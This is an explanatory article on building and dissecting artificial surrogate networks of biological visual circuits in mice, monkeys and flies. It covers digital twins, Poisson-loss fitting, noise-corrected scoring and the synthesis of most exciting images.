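# Dissecting trained surrogate networks of neural circuits to find how representations are structured

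## What a surrogate network of a neural circuit is and why it is taken apart

A surrogate network is an artificial neural network that stands in for a biological neural circuit, such as a retina or a patch of visual cortex. It is a computer program built from layers of many simple units, each of which adds up weighted signals from other units and passes on a single number. Neuroscientists train the network by adjusting the weights until it reproduces much of what the circuit does, and then run experiments on it that they could not run on the animal. Much of the work concerns vision in mice, monkeys, salamanders and flies.

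Once a surrogate predicts a circuit's responses well, researchers take it apart by measuring its units one by one, silencing some of them, and tracing which ones produce a given response. They hope to learn from its organisation how the living circuit represents the world. This is difficult because a network can make correct predictions through a mechanism that no brain uses.

### Why experiment on a stand-in

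Recording time is scarce. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes models of mouse visual cortex trained on single sessions of around an hour, and names the animal's attentiveness and the stability of the recording device as limits on session length. One of the mice was also due for electron microscopy, which maps the wiring but destroys the tissue. The 14 recordings from that mouse yielded an average of only 42 minutes of training data each. Experimenters must also choose between recording a few neurons and recording many with poorer timing, according to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024).

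A trained network has none of these limits. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* that an experimenter can measure every unit and layer under any stimulus, and can disturb any of them. The work can continue after the animal has died. Andreas Tolias, senior author of the mouse study, told Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as ‘digital twins’ in research*, that researchers can run many experiments on the model and then take the most promising ones back to the real brain. Researchers call an experiment on the surrogate an in silico experiment.

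### Receptive field, tuning and representation

A neuron in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes, responds to light in only one small part of the visual field, called its receptive field. *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* recounts that Sherrington originally used the term for the area of skin where a stimulus could trigger a reflex, and that Hartline later applied it to the retina. Kuffler then found concentric "on" and "off" zones inside retinal receptive fields, so the term now usually covers the pattern within the region as well as its position.

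Hubel and Wiesel discovered that V1 neurons also respond selectively to orientation. This neuron might fire most for a vertical edge, less for a tilted one and hardly at all for a horizontal one. A plot of its firing rate against the edge's angle is its orientation tuning curve. Tuning is how a unit's response changes with a property of the stimulus, such as angle, contrast or direction of motion.

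A circuit represents a property when a later stage, or an experimenter, could recover that property from the circuit's activity. The activity of one neuron is rarely enough. A moderate response from the neuron that prefers vertical edges could come from a faint vertical edge or a bold tilted one. Comparing its response with those of its neighbours, which prefer other angles, mostly resolves the ambiguity. So a list of tuning curves, however long, does not describe a representation without an account of how the whole population is arranged.

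### The linear-nonlinear model and where it fails

The simplest quantitative model of the V1 neuron has two steps:

r = f(w · s + b)

In this equation, s is the image as a list of pixel contrasts (positive for brighter than average, negative for darker), w is a list of weights of the same length, b is an offset, and f is a rising curve that keeps the firing rate r from going below zero. The weights act as a template, and the firing rate rises as the image matches it more closely. Laid out as a picture, w is the neuron's receptive field. *From deep learning to mechanistic understanding in neuroscience* (Tanaka, Nayebi and colleagues, 2019) gives a more general definition. If r = F(s) is a neuron's full response function, the linear receptive field is the slope of F at a blank stimulus, which is the first term of a Taylor expansion and leaves out any part of the response beyond that term.

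The model works reasonably well for the V1 neurons that Hubel and Wiesel called simple cells, but not for complex cells. *Estimating receptive fields of simple and complex cells in early visual cortex* explains that a complex cell is insensitive to phase, which means it responds about equally wherever the light and dark bars of a striped pattern fall within its receptive field. Swapping the light and dark bars turns s into −s, which changes the template match from w · s to −w · s. The neuron fires strongly in both cases and weakly to a blank screen, whose match of zero lies exactly between them. A curve that only rises cannot be high at both ends and low in the middle. The standard fix, known as the energy model, uses two templates a quarter-cycle apart and adds the squares of their matches, (w₁ · s)² + (w₂ · s)², which stays constant as the stripes move.

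In both macaque and mouse V1, the linear-nonlinear model predicts responses to natural images much less well than a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters at every position in the image. Cadena, Denfield and colleagues (2019), in *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images*, fitted several models to 166 neurons in two monkeys. They scored each model on explainable variance, the part of a neuron's variation that depends on the stimulus and not on trial-to-trial noise. The linear-nonlinear model captured 16.3% of it and a convolutional network captured 49.8%. A bank of hand-built edge filters with energy terms captured 45.6%, closing most of the gap without deep learning. In mouse V1, Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2025), in *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons*, found 31% for the linear-nonlinear model and 73%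 for a convolutional network.

A fixed template describes neurons further along the visual pathway even less well. Neurons in inferotemporal cortex, an area that supports object recognition, can keep their preference for an object when its size, position or rotation changes, as *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network* notes. Because the pixels that matter change whenever the object shifts, no single set of pixel weights can describe this preference. Nonlinearity also appears earlier in the pathway than textbooks suggest. Many ganglion cells, the output neurons of the retina, sum light nonlinearly over their receptive fields, according to *Simple model for encoding natural images by retinal ganglion cells*. Raval, Oaks-Leaf and colleagues (2026), in *Origin and functional impact of early nonlinearities in primate retina*, trace some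 of this nonlinearity to the outer retina, ahead of the ganglion cells.

### Three kinds of surrogate

Researchers build a more flexible model in three main ways, which differ in what the network is trained on and what its parts correspond to.

A digital twin is a surrogate fitted to the recorded responses of particular neurons in particular animals. It usually has a core, the layers that all the modelled neurons share, and a readout, a set of weights for each neuron that turns the core's output into that neuron's predicted response. Each output of the twin is a model neuron that corresponds to one recorded neuron. The units inside the core, called hidden units, are not fitted to individual neurons. Wang and colleagues trained one core on data from eight mice and reused it for new animals.

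A task-trained surrogate learns a task that the animal also performs, and researchers compare it with neurons only afterwards. Yamins, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex*, trained a network to recognise objects without using neural data. They then used recordings from 168 sites in monkey inferotemporal cortex only to fit a weighted sum of the network's top-layer units to each site. On new images, these sums predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance, nearly double what the best earlier models achieved. Training a network on brain responses instead does not always improve accuracy. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity* reports that, in four higher visual areas of the human brain, networks trained on brain responses were about as accurate as networks trained on tasks.

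In a wiring-constrained surrogate, a measured wiring diagram (a connectome) fixes or limits the connections. Lappalainen and colleagues built one for the motion pathways of the fruit fly, with 45,669 neurons of 64 cell types and about 1.5 million connections. The number of synapses in the connectome set the relative strength of connections between the same two types of cell, and all cells of a type shared their properties. That left 734 numbers, which the network learned by being trained to estimate motion in video, again without neural recordings. The team then checked the network's predictions against 26 published studies of fly neurons.

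All three differ from a biophysical simulation, which is built from the physics of cells. The modeller writes equations for membranes, ion channels and synapses, fills in measured values where they exist, and sees what activity results. Many values are missing, and Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017), in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome*, observe that realistic networks of spiking neurons remain underconstrained even with the best available connectivity data, so modellers have to explore ranges of parameters. A surrogate gets its unknown values from training. In a digital twin or a task-trained network, those values do not represent physical properties of membranes or synapses. The fly model is closest to a simulation because its parameters are time constants, resting potentials and synapse strengths, but it reduces most neurons to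 a single electrical compartment and omits electrical synapses and neuromodulation.

### The black-box objection

The linear-nonlinear model predicts badly, but anyone can plot its template and look at it. A deep network predicts better but has no part that is as easy to interpret. Tanaka and colleagues worried that neuroscientists may be "replacing one inscrutable black box (the brain), with another". Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) raise the same concern about the newest digital twins in *How ‘Neural’ is a Neural Foundation Model?*, arguing that the models' black-box nature limits their use for understanding the brain.

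Size is only part of what makes a surrogate network hard to understand. The convolutional network that Cadena and colleagues fitted had fewer adjustable parameters in total (167,858) than their linear-nonlinear models of the same neurons (265,766), but it is opaque because its weights act through several layers, so the effect of one weight depends on many others. We also cannot infer the circuit's complexity from the network's. Cadena and colleagues concluded that their best models needed at least four nonlinear steps, but Du and colleagues later explained more of the variance in the same monkey recordings (56%) with two convolutional layers.

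Tanaka and colleagues set three requirements, beyond predicting responses, that a surrogate network would have to meet to answer the objection. An unusual response in the salamander retina illustrates them. When one flash is left out of a regular train, some ganglion cells fire a large burst at about the time the missing flash was due. A network trained on natural films reproduces this burst.

- Its intermediate computations should match those of the circuit. On the way to the burst, the hidden units should do what the retina's own interneurons do.
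- It should yield conceptual insight. Someone should be able to explain why a missing flash produces more firing than a flash does.
- That explanation should suggest new hypotheses that an experiment could test.

A network could meet any one of these demands and miss the others. A perfect copy of the retina's interneurons might be as hard to understand as the retina, and a clear explanation of the network might not hold for the animal. The first demand is the hardest to check because it requires recordings from cells in the middle of the circuit, where data tend to be scarce. Tanaka and colleagues chose the retina partly because decades of physiology had already supplied some such data.

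### Levels of structure, and which part of the network to probe

Researchers look for structure at three levels. At the level of single units, they use tuning curves, as physiologists do for neurons, to find what each unit responds to. At the level of population geometry, they treat the response to each stimulus as a point in a space with one axis per unit, then examine which stimuli are close together and how many dimensions the responses spread over. At the level of mechanism, they identify which units combine, and with what sign and timing, to produce a particular output. Findings at one level do not answer the questions at the others. For example, a hidden unit may prefer vertical edges but contribute nothing to the response under study.

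Lima and colleagues divide the field a little differently, into unit tuning, population geometry and linear decodability. They measure decodability with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the frozen network's activity to test whether a feature such as orientation can be read from it. A probe combines the activity of many units, so it belongs with the population-level analyses. Their scheme does not include mechanism, and they state that digital twins are not circuit-level mechanistic models of cortex.

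At every level, it matters whether the experimenter probes the outputs or the hidden units. Each output of a digital twin stands for a recorded neuron, so a finding about that output is a prediction experimenters can test in the neuron itself. Wang and colleagues did this for about 30,000 neurons in three mice. They measured tuning for orientation, direction and position in the living animals, then showed the same stimuli to the twins and compared the results cell by cell.

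Findings about hidden units are less secure, because a network's accuracy in predicting neurons does not determine how it works inside. Lima and colleagues trained eight digital twins of mouse V1 on the same recordings, varying only the design of the visual layers. Two of the designs predicted neurons almost equally well, with average correlations of 0.527 and 0.533 between predicted and recorded activity. Yet a linear probe that chose among eight orientations was right 78% of the time on hidden activity from one design and 61% on the other. The 61% figure varied a good deal between training runs, so the exact gap is uncertain. In the model of Wang and colleagues, the outputs agreed with mouse neurons in their selectivity for orientation and direction, but Bertram and colleagues found that the early layers contained a group of units that responded strongly to everything, a type of cell the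 retina does not have.

Tests on hidden units support claims only about the model until someone matches those units to cells. In the fly network, every unit already corresponds to an identified type of neuron, but this does not guarantee that the unit has the right tuning. Lappalainen and colleagues trained 50 networks with the same wiring on the same task. The unit representing a motion-detecting neuron called T4c preferred upward motion in some networks, downward motion in others, and no direction in the rest. Recordings from real flies had already shown that T4c prefers upward motion, so the team could tell which networks had it right.

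## Fitting the surrogate and testing it before looking inside

Researchers fit a digital twin to an animal's responses to images or video, then test its predictions on footage held back from the fitting. There is little point in taking the network apart if it predicts poorly, and even when it predicts well, it matters which kinds of stimuli it was tested on. The mouse model of Wang and colleagues illustrates both the fitting and the testing.

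### From video to predicted response

Wang and colleagues used calcium imaging to record about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. In this method, the neurons carry a protein that glows when they are active. A microscope scans the tissue six or seven times a second, and software estimates each neuron's firing from changes in brightness. The mice watched video with their heads fixed above a treadmill while instruments logged their running speed, pupil size and eye position.

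The network has four parts, which the team trained together when fitting a single recording:

1. The perspective module estimates what reached the retina. It infers the direction of gaze from the pupil's position and traces light rays between the retina and the monitor.
2. The modulation module condenses running speed and pupil size into eight numbers that describe the animal's state of arousal.
3. The core combines the two. Its first layers are filters that cover a patch of the frame and a short stretch of time. Recurrent layers then carry information from frame to frame and mix in the behavioural signal. The core's output is 512 feature maps, each a grid showing how strongly one learned feature is present at each place in the scene.
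4. The readout assigns each neuron one position on those maps and 512 weights.

If h is the list of 512 feature values at the neuron's position, w is its list of weights and b is an offset, the predicted response is

r = exp(h · w + b)

This is the linear-nonlinear model again, with learned features in place of pixels and an exponential as the rising curve. Each neuron's position is hard to learn, because reading the features at a single point gives little information about whether another point would predict the neuron's response better. During training, the team therefore drew each position at random from a narrow distribution centred on the current best guess. The distributions narrowed further as training continued, and the team used their centres for testing.

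### The Poisson loss

Training needs a number that says how wrong a prediction is. Wang and colleagues used the Poisson loss, summed over all neurons and time points:

L = Σ (r − y log r)

Here y is the recorded response and r is the predicted one. The formula comes from a standard model in which a neuron fires at random, with an average of r spikes per time bin. Under this model, the Poisson distribution gives the probability of y spikes as r^y · e^(−r) / y!. The negative logarithm of that probability is r − y log r + log y!. The formula omits the last term because it does not contain r, so changes to the network cannot affect it.

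For a recorded response of 2 spikes, the loss is 1.00 if the network predicts 1, 0.61 if it predicts 2 and 1.23 if it predicts 4. If the same clip evokes 1, 2 and 6 spikes on three showings, the summed loss for a prediction of r spikes is 3r − 9 log r, which is lowest at the average, r = 3. Minimising the loss therefore moves the network's prediction towards the neuron's mean response to the clip.

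Squared error also has its minimum at the mean, but it penalizes all misses of the same size equally. Predicting 1 spike when the neuron fired 3 adds as much loss as predicting 20 when it fired 22. Under the Poisson loss, the first miss adds 1.30 to the minimum and the second only 0.10. This weighting suits neurons, whose responses tend to vary more when they fire more. The choice of loss affected accuracy more than any design feature that Wang and colleagues tested. Accuracy differed by 9.6% between the two losses, while removing the perspective module lowered it by 2.3% and removing the modulation module lowered it by 2.8%.

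### Scoring a noisy neuron

A neuron responds differently each time the same clip is shown, and a model whose only input is the clip cannot predict that variation. For example, if a neuron's average responses to four clips are 2, 4, 6 and 8 spikes, the variance of these averages is 5. If the spike counts follow a Poisson distribution, the variance of single responses to each clip equals their average, so noise adds another 5 on average. The total variance of single responses is then 10. A perfect model, which predicts the average response to each clip, can explain only half of it, so its correlation with single responses is √(5/10), or 0.71.

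Averaging ten showings of each image cuts the noise variance from 5 to 0.5. The same perfect model now scores √(5/5.5), or 0.95. The table compares the perfect model with a flawed one whose predictions correlate at 0.8 with the neuron's true averages.

| Score | Perfect model | Flawed model |
|---|---|---|
| Single-trial correlation | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| Correlation with the average of ten repeats | 0.95 | 0.76 |
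| Noise-corrected correlation | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Noise-corrected explained variance | 100% | 64% |

The last row is the square of the row above it if the model's predictions have the right scale. It corresponds to the explainable-variance scores that Cadena and colleagues reported for macaque V1.

For the noise correction, Wang and colleagues divided the correlation with the repeat average by an estimate of the score a perfect model would get:

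CC_norm = CC_abs / CC_max

CC_max = √[ (N · Var(ȳ) − V) / ((N − 1) · Var(ȳ)) ]

N is the number of repeats, Var(ȳ) is the variance of the averaged response, and V is the variance of the response within a single repeat, averaged over repeats. In the example, N is 10, Var(ȳ) is 5.5 and V is 10, which gives 0.95 as before.

A model's raw score can be much higher against the average of repeated trials than against single trials. In *The functional organization of retinal input to the mouse superior colliculus*, Qiu, Schmors and colleagues (2026) fitted a twin to the endings of retinal nerve fibres in the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that triggers escape and orienting movements. The twin's median correlation was 0.500 with single trials and 0.761 with the average across repeats. Comparing one model's single-trial score with another's repeat-average score would be badly misleading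 about both models.

The corrected score is unreliable for neurons that barely respond to the stimulus, because it is divided by a ceiling that is close to zero and uncertain. Researchers often exclude such neurons. Ding, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Functional connectomics reveals general wiring rule in mouse visual cortex*, used the Wang twin to compare the tuning of connected neurons, and kept only those with a ceiling above 0.4 and an uncorrected correlation with the repeat average above 0.2. Of the 4,811 neurons on the receiving side of the connections, 3,920 passed.

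### Why a core can serve many animals

On recordings from an earlier study, Wang and colleagues' network was 25 to 46% more accurate than the previous best video model of mouse visual cortex. It also predicted the activity of neurons in three higher visual areas about as well as that of neurons in V1. But each network in these tests was trained only on one recording of around an hour.

Sharing a core across mice avoids this limit, because neurons in different mice respond to similar features and a network can learn those features once from pooled recordings. Adding a new neuron requires fitting only its 512 weights, two position coordinates and an offset. Wang and colleagues trained a core on more than 900 minutes of responses from about 66,000 neurons in eight mice, froze it, and fitted the network's other three parts to four new mice. For comparison, they trained a complete network of the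 same design from scratch on each new mouse.

The complete networks needed more than 60 minutes of video to pass a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.65 in every mouse, while those with the shared core needed less than 30. Recordings were short in the mouse whose brain was later imaged with electron microscopy. For that mouse, sharing the core raised the median correlation from 0.48–0.65 across recordings to 0.58–0.76. The team tuned the network's design settings on different mice from the ones they tested it on.

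Qiu and colleagues found the same benefit in the superior colliculus. They trained a core on two mice and fitted only the readouts to a third, which gave better predictions than training a whole network on the third mouse alone. Features that transfer between animals are unlikely to be quirks of one recording, but they could still come from the network's design, which is the same for every animal.

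### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of stimulus

A network can predict responses to held-out video for the wrong reason, because the held-out video is the same kind of footage as the training video. In natural scenes, visual features tend to occur together. A moving edge, for instance, often has a texture on one side. If a neuron responds to the edge but the network predicts its response from the texture, the predictions will be right on most natural clips, including the held-out ones, but wrong when an experimenter shows a moving edge with no texture.

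Such failures matter for dissection because the experimenter probes the network with gratings, dots and synthetic images that look nothing like its training footage. Good predictions on held-out video do not show that the network's responses to those stimuli are accurate. Wang and colleagues note that earlier models trained on natural video did poorly on artificial stimuli.

They tested their twins on five kinds of stimulus that no part of the network had been trained on: still photographs, drifting striped patches, flashing dots, drifting noise with a clear orientation, and fields of moving dots. Networks with a shared core predicted responses to all five better than networks trained from scratch. For the striped patches, the shared-core networks passed a median noise-corrected correlation of 0.55 with 16 minutes of recordings from the new mouse watching natural video, while networks trained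 from scratch needed more than an hour.

The cell-by-cell comparison of tuning in some 30,000 neurons was a stricter test, because it asked whether an experiment on the twin would lead to the same conclusion about each neuron as an experiment on the animal. The neurons came from V1 and three higher visual areas. For orientation and direction, the team used oriented noise drifting in 16 directions, and computed two indices from each neuron's mean response r(θ) to direction θ:

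OSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(i2θ)| / Σ r(θ)

DSI = |Σ r(θ) · e^(iθ)| / Σ r(θ)

Each term is an arrow whose length is the response and whose angle is the direction of motion. The orientation index (OSI) doubles the angle so that opposite directions, which share an orientation, point the same way. If a neuron gives 10 spikes to leftward motion, 10 to rightward motion and none to up or down, its OSI is 1 because the two arrows line up, and its direction index (DSI) is 0 because without doubling they cancel.

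Both indices agreed closely between mouse and twin. Among neurons with an orientation index above 0.5 in the twin (11% of the total), the preferred orientations in mouse and twin differed by a median of 4 degrees. With the threshold lowered to 0.3 (43% of neurons), the median difference was 7 degrees. To compare preferred positions, the team flashed dark dots across the screen. Most neurons were not strongly tuned to the dots' location, but for those that were in the twin, the preferred locations differed by a median of about 2 degrees of visual angle. The close matches in preferred orientation and location therefore concern strongly tuned neurons, and a preferred orientation means little for a neuron that responds about equally to all orientations.

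Other groups have relied on these results. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, for example, cites the twin's accuracy on unfamiliar stimuli to justify using it to measure properties that nobody measured in the mouse. Ding and colleagues are more cautious and say that each new kind of stimulus still needs its own validation. Qiu and colleagues trained their twin on natural films and found that it also predicted responses to flickering light and moving bars. They then used it to predict which retinal inputs detect an approaching object when it reaches a visual angle of roughly 10 to 15 degrees. They present this prediction as a hypothesis because they have not yet tested it in mice.

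Testing networks on unfamiliar stimuli rules out many wrong ones, but those that pass can still differ internally, as Lima and colleagues found for equally accurate twins.

### Where the twin and classical measurements disagree

The readout gives each model neuron a position in the visual field, which can serve as an estimate of its receptive field centre. Ding and colleagues compared this estimate with one from the classical method, which flashes dots across the screen and averages the frames, giving more weight to those that drew a stronger response. The two estimates correlated strongly, but the readout positions tended to lie closer to the middle of the monitor.

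Ding and colleagues suggest that the network's architecture may favour central positions, or that the network may be more accurate because the classical average assumes that the neuron adds up light linearly and the network does not. When they applied the classical method to the twin, flashing dots at it and averaging its responses, the resulting centres matched those measured in mice. The twin's outputs therefore reproduced the experiment even though one of its internal parameters, taken literally, gave a different answer. The study's main conclusions were the same with either estimate, but they advise care in interpreting a twin's internal representations.

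When the twin disagrees with measurements from the animal, the error may lie in the measurements, which are noisy too. Ding and colleagues studied how similarly pairs of neurons respond to natural video. In a separate group of mice, they measured this similarity with 30 clips, each shown ten times, and used the result as a benchmark. The twin's estimates, made with clips absent from its training, came closer to the benchmark than direct measurements based on only six of the repeated clips. The mouse with the wiring data had only six repeated clips, so the twin's estimates for that animal were probably more accurate than direct measurements.

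Their orientation test was easier than that of Wang and colleagues in one respect. They fitted everything outside the core to oriented noise as well as natural video, to bring the twin's orientation tuning closer to the recordings. The good match they report for orientation is therefore on a kind of stimulus used in the fitting.

### Larger twins and the limits of scale

The Enigma Project, led by Andreas Tolias at Stanford, aims to build a general model of the brain from recordings of neural activity, vision and behaviour. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from this project trained on 323 recordings from 73 mice, covering more than 2.3 million neurons.

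OmniMouse replaces the core and readout with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It takes in video, behaviour and short stretches of each neuron's activity, each labelled with a learned list of numbers that identifies the neuron. The team hid different parts of the data and trained the network to fill them in. The same network can therefore predict a neuron's activity from video, from its own past activity or from other neurons, and can also predict running speed and gaze from neural activity.

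OmniMouse's scores look low beside those of Wang and colleagues, but they are single-trial correlations without noise correction, which the team chose so that they could compare all the tasks on one scale. The version with 80 million parameters reached a correlation of 0.34 when forecasting one second of activity from the previous second plus the video. In predicting mouse responses to video, OmniMouse scored 0.33 on this measure, compared with 0.29 for the winner of a 2023 public competition. Adding the activity of 256 other neurons to the video gave a correlation of 0.37. The usual noise ceiling does not apply when a model also receives the activity of other neurons, because many neurons share some of the variation between trials.

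Adding recordings improved the predictions much more than enlarging the network did. For a network with 5 million parameters, going from 8 recordings to 323 raised the forecasting score from 0.25 to 0.32. With all 323 recordings, going from 1 million parameters to 300 million raised it from 0.31 to 0.34, and nearly all of that gain came by 80 million. Stanford's *The Enigma Project* describes plans for networks of about a billion parameters. On this evidence, networks that large would need much richer data to justify their size.

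A small network gives up little accuracy, which is fairly good news for anyone who wants to look inside. Willeke and colleagues list the difficulty of interpreting large transformers among their model's limitations. In *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026) instead started with a highly predictive model of V4, a mid-level visual area in monkeys, and searched for much smaller models.

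### Choosing between a twin and a task-trained surrogate

The choice depends largely on how many neurons are available. With tens of thousands, as in mice, a network can learn its features from the recordings alone. Wang and colleagues write that models fitted to neural data are overtaking task-trained ones as datasets grow. Willeke and colleagues found that about 60,000 neurons from eight mice were enough for strong predictions.

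Monkey recordings are usually much smaller, so researchers can reuse the core of a network already trained on a task. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* takes this approach for its twins of macaque V1 and V4. Their cores are layers from pretrained vision networks, and only the neuron-specific readouts were fitted to the recordings of 453 neurons in V1 and 394 in V4. The team analysed only neurons whose predicted responses correlated above 0.4 with the average response across repeats. This left 443 neurons in V1 but only 205 in V4, so conclusions from the V4 twin apply to about half the cells recorded there. A later version of the paper adds that the team could confirm equal accuracy at high and low activity only for neurons that do not fire sparsely.

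A twin also has an advantage over a task-trained network when nobody knows what task the circuit performs. Lowet, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *A hippocampal digital Twin reveals latent structure in freely flying bats*, fitted a twin to neurons in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory and navigation, while bats chose their own flight paths. To use a task-trained network, the researchers would have had to decide beforehand what the hippocampus computes during such flights. The twin predicted both neural activity and behaviour, and generalised across recording sessions.

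A task-trained surrogate can help explain why a circuit has the features it has. A twin's resemblance to the neurons does little to explain this, because its designers trained it to resemble them. When a network trained only to recognise objects develops features that predict neural responses, as in the work of Yamins and colleagues, the match is evidence that the demands of object recognition helped to shape those neurons. However, the researchers still fit a weighted sum of the network's units to each recording site, which weakens the evidence because a flexible enough fit can match the recordings using features that the brain does not use.

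## Finding the images that drive or silence each model neuron

When a twin predicts a neuron's responses well even to unfamiliar stimuli, researchers can use it to search for the image that makes the neuron fire most, or for one that silences it. They can rank a large bank of existing images by predicted response, or start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the predicted response stops rising. They can then show the selected images to the animal and check whether the neuron responds as predicted.

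### Screening a large image bank

*Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* ran 1,281,167 photographs from ImageNet, a collection widely used to train image classifiers, through its twins of macaque V1 and V4. A monkey viewed at most about 20,000 images a day, so showing it the whole collection would have taken more than two months. The twins made it possible to rank all the photographs by each model neuron's predicted response and look at the highest and lowest.

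Before sorting, the team masked each photograph to leave only the region over the receptive fields, and rescaled its pixels to a fixed norm, ‖s‖ = √(Σ sᵢ²), where sᵢ is the contrast of pixel i. Visual neurons generally respond more to the same picture at higher contrast, so without the rescaling, high-contrast photographs would top the list whatever they showed. A fixed norm does not completely remove the effect of contrast, because a nonlinear neuron's response also depends on where in the image the contrast falls. After a reviewer raised this, the team conceded that contrast might still explain part of the suppression they report.

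Screening returns natural images, but it works only if the bank contains images that strongly drive or silence the neuron. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a search of 41 million photograph crops for images that drive model mouse V1 neurons. Only 0.006% of the crops drove a model neuron at least 85% as strongly as the best synthetic image, and only 37% of the neurons had more than 20 such crops.

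### Synthesising an image by gradient ascent

A trained network is a smooth enough function that a computer can work out how much the predicted response r would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. Together these numbers form the gradient, ∇r, which has one entry per pixel. Gradient ascent starts from noise and repeats two operations:

s ← s + η ∇r(s)

s ← c · s / ‖s‖

Here η is a small step size and c is the contrast limit. Adding the gradient raises the predicted response, and rescaling returns the image to the permitted contrast. The final image is the neuron's most exciting input. Subtracting the gradient leads to the least exciting input. The search can also target a rate in between. *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images in primary visual cortex* adjusted white noise until a network predicted that a monkey V1 neuron would fire at a chosen rate.

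Without a contrast limit, the search might never end, because doubling an image's contrast doubles its match to a linear filter and the predicted response could keep climbing. The search would also drift towards contrasts beyond those of the training images, where no training data support the twin's predictions. The bipartite invariance study set its limit at the average contrast of the training photographs within a typical neuron's receptive field.

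Gradient ascent also tends to fill the image with fine speckle. To reduce this, the same team blurred the gradient slightly at each of 1,000 steps. For V4, the dual-feature team treated the image as a sum of striped patterns. The search could shift each pattern sideways, but its strength was fixed at its average across 10,000 natural photographs.

### A check on neurons with known filters

For a linear-nonlinear neuron, r = f(w · s + b), the answer is known in advance. The gradient is

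∇r = f′(w · s + b) w

Wherever f is rising, the factor in front of w is a positive number, so each step adds a multiple of the filter w to the image, and the rescaling shrinks everything else.

Suppose an image has only two pixels, the filter is (0.6, 0.8), the contrast limit is 1, and f passes the match through unchanged. If the search starts at (1, 0), the match is 0.60. A step of size 1 gives (1.6, 0.8), which rescales to (0.89, 0.45), with a match of 0.89. Another step gives (0.77, 0.64), with a match of 0.97. The image is getting closer to the filter, (0.6, 0.8).

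No other image of the same contrast can do better. The match equals ‖w‖ · ‖s‖ · cos θ, where θ is the angle between filter and image, and it is largest when the two point the same way. The least exciting input is −w, the filter's photographic negative. (Blurring the gradient makes the search settle on a slightly blurred filter.)

Researchers can therefore test their software on a simulated neuron whose filter they chose. If a real neuron's most exciting input looks different from its linear receptive field, the neuron is doing something that a linear filter cannot describe.

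### The first closed-loop tests

The surrogate's best image for a neuron is a prediction, which experimenters can check with a closed-loop test. They present stimuli designed on the surrogate to the same animal or brain area and compare the responses with the predictions. Two groups published such tests in 2019.

A group at Baylor College of Medicine and the University of Tübingen recorded more than 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. The mice viewed 5,000 photographs once each and another 100 ten times each. The researchers trained a convolutional network on the responses overnight and used it to synthesise most exciting inputs for 150 neurons per mouse. Over the next days, they located the same neurons under the microscope and showed the mice the synthesised images. They called the whole procedure an inception loop.

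They also showed each neuron its own linear receptive field as a picture. Of the 750 neurons, 569 responded more strongly to the most exciting input than to this picture. The difference was statistically significant for 228 of those neurons individually, while 10 neurons showed a significant difference in the opposite direction. In one mouse, the researchers compared the synthetic images with stronger alternatives. One was the best Gabor patch, a small set of parallel stripes that fades at the edges and is the textbook stimulus for V1. Of 150 neurons, 131 responded more to the most exciting input than to this patch, and 114 responded more to it than to the best of 5,000 new photographs, cropped and contrast-matched to the synthetic image.

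Many of the synthetic images contained corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. To find the source of this detail, the researchers fitted a linear-nonlinear model to the network's predictions. The resulting receptive fields were virtually identical to those computed from the living neurons, so the network had captured the linear part of the neurons' behaviour, and the additional detail reflected the nonlinear part.

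Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, modelled area V4 in macaques with a task-trained surrogate. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses their recordings, describes the design. Three monkeys viewed 640 greyscale pictures of objects on unrelated backgrounds, each shown 31 to 51 times. The surrogate predicted each recording site's response from the internal activity of AlexNet, an early image classifier.

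Bashivan and colleagues then synthesised images to push a single site past the highest rate that any of the naturalistic pictures had produced. They synthesised others to make one site in a group of 5 to 40 very active while keeping its neighbours quiet. They report that the images drove sites beyond naturally occurring levels and gave unprecedented independent control over the population, although they called the method "not yet perfect". The "naturally occurring" levels were those produced by the hundreds of pictures they had shown. Very few natural images come close to a neuron's maximum, so a much larger set might have narrowed the gap between responses to natural and synthesised images.

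A member of the team told MIT News that the models were useful whether or not anyone understood how they worked. A successful closed-loop test confirms the surrogate's predictions, but it doesn't show how the network produces them.

### Why one best image hides invariance

A neuron is invariant to a change in the image if its response stays high when the image changes in that way. A complex cell, for example, tolerates shifts in the phase of a striped pattern. In the energy model its response is (w₁ · s)² + (w₂ · s)². If the two templates have unit length and are at right angles to each other, every image of the form

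s = c (cos φ · w₁ + sin φ · w₂)

gives the same response, c² cos² φ + c² sin² φ = c². The cell therefore has a whole ring of best images, one for each phase φ. Gradient ascent stops at one of them, depending on the noise it started from. Anyone who saw only that image could mistake the cell for a simple cell that prefers that particular phase.

To expose such invariances, the bipartite team synthesised 20 images per neuron that were as different from one another as possible while all still exciting the neuron. They call these varied exciting inputs. The search minimises

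L = (1/n) Σ max(0.85 − rᵢ / r_MEI, 0) − λ · min d(Iᵢ, Iⱼ)

In this formula, n is the number of images, rᵢ is the predicted response to image Iᵢ, r_MEI is the predicted response to the most exciting input, and d is the pixel-by-pixel distance between two images. The sum penalises any image whose predicted response falls below 85% of r_MEI. The remaining term rewards a large distance between the two most similar images in the set. If the search maximised the average distance instead, the images could form two distant clusters of near-duplicates. The weight λ sets how much diversity counts, and the team used the largest value that kept every image above the 85% threshold.

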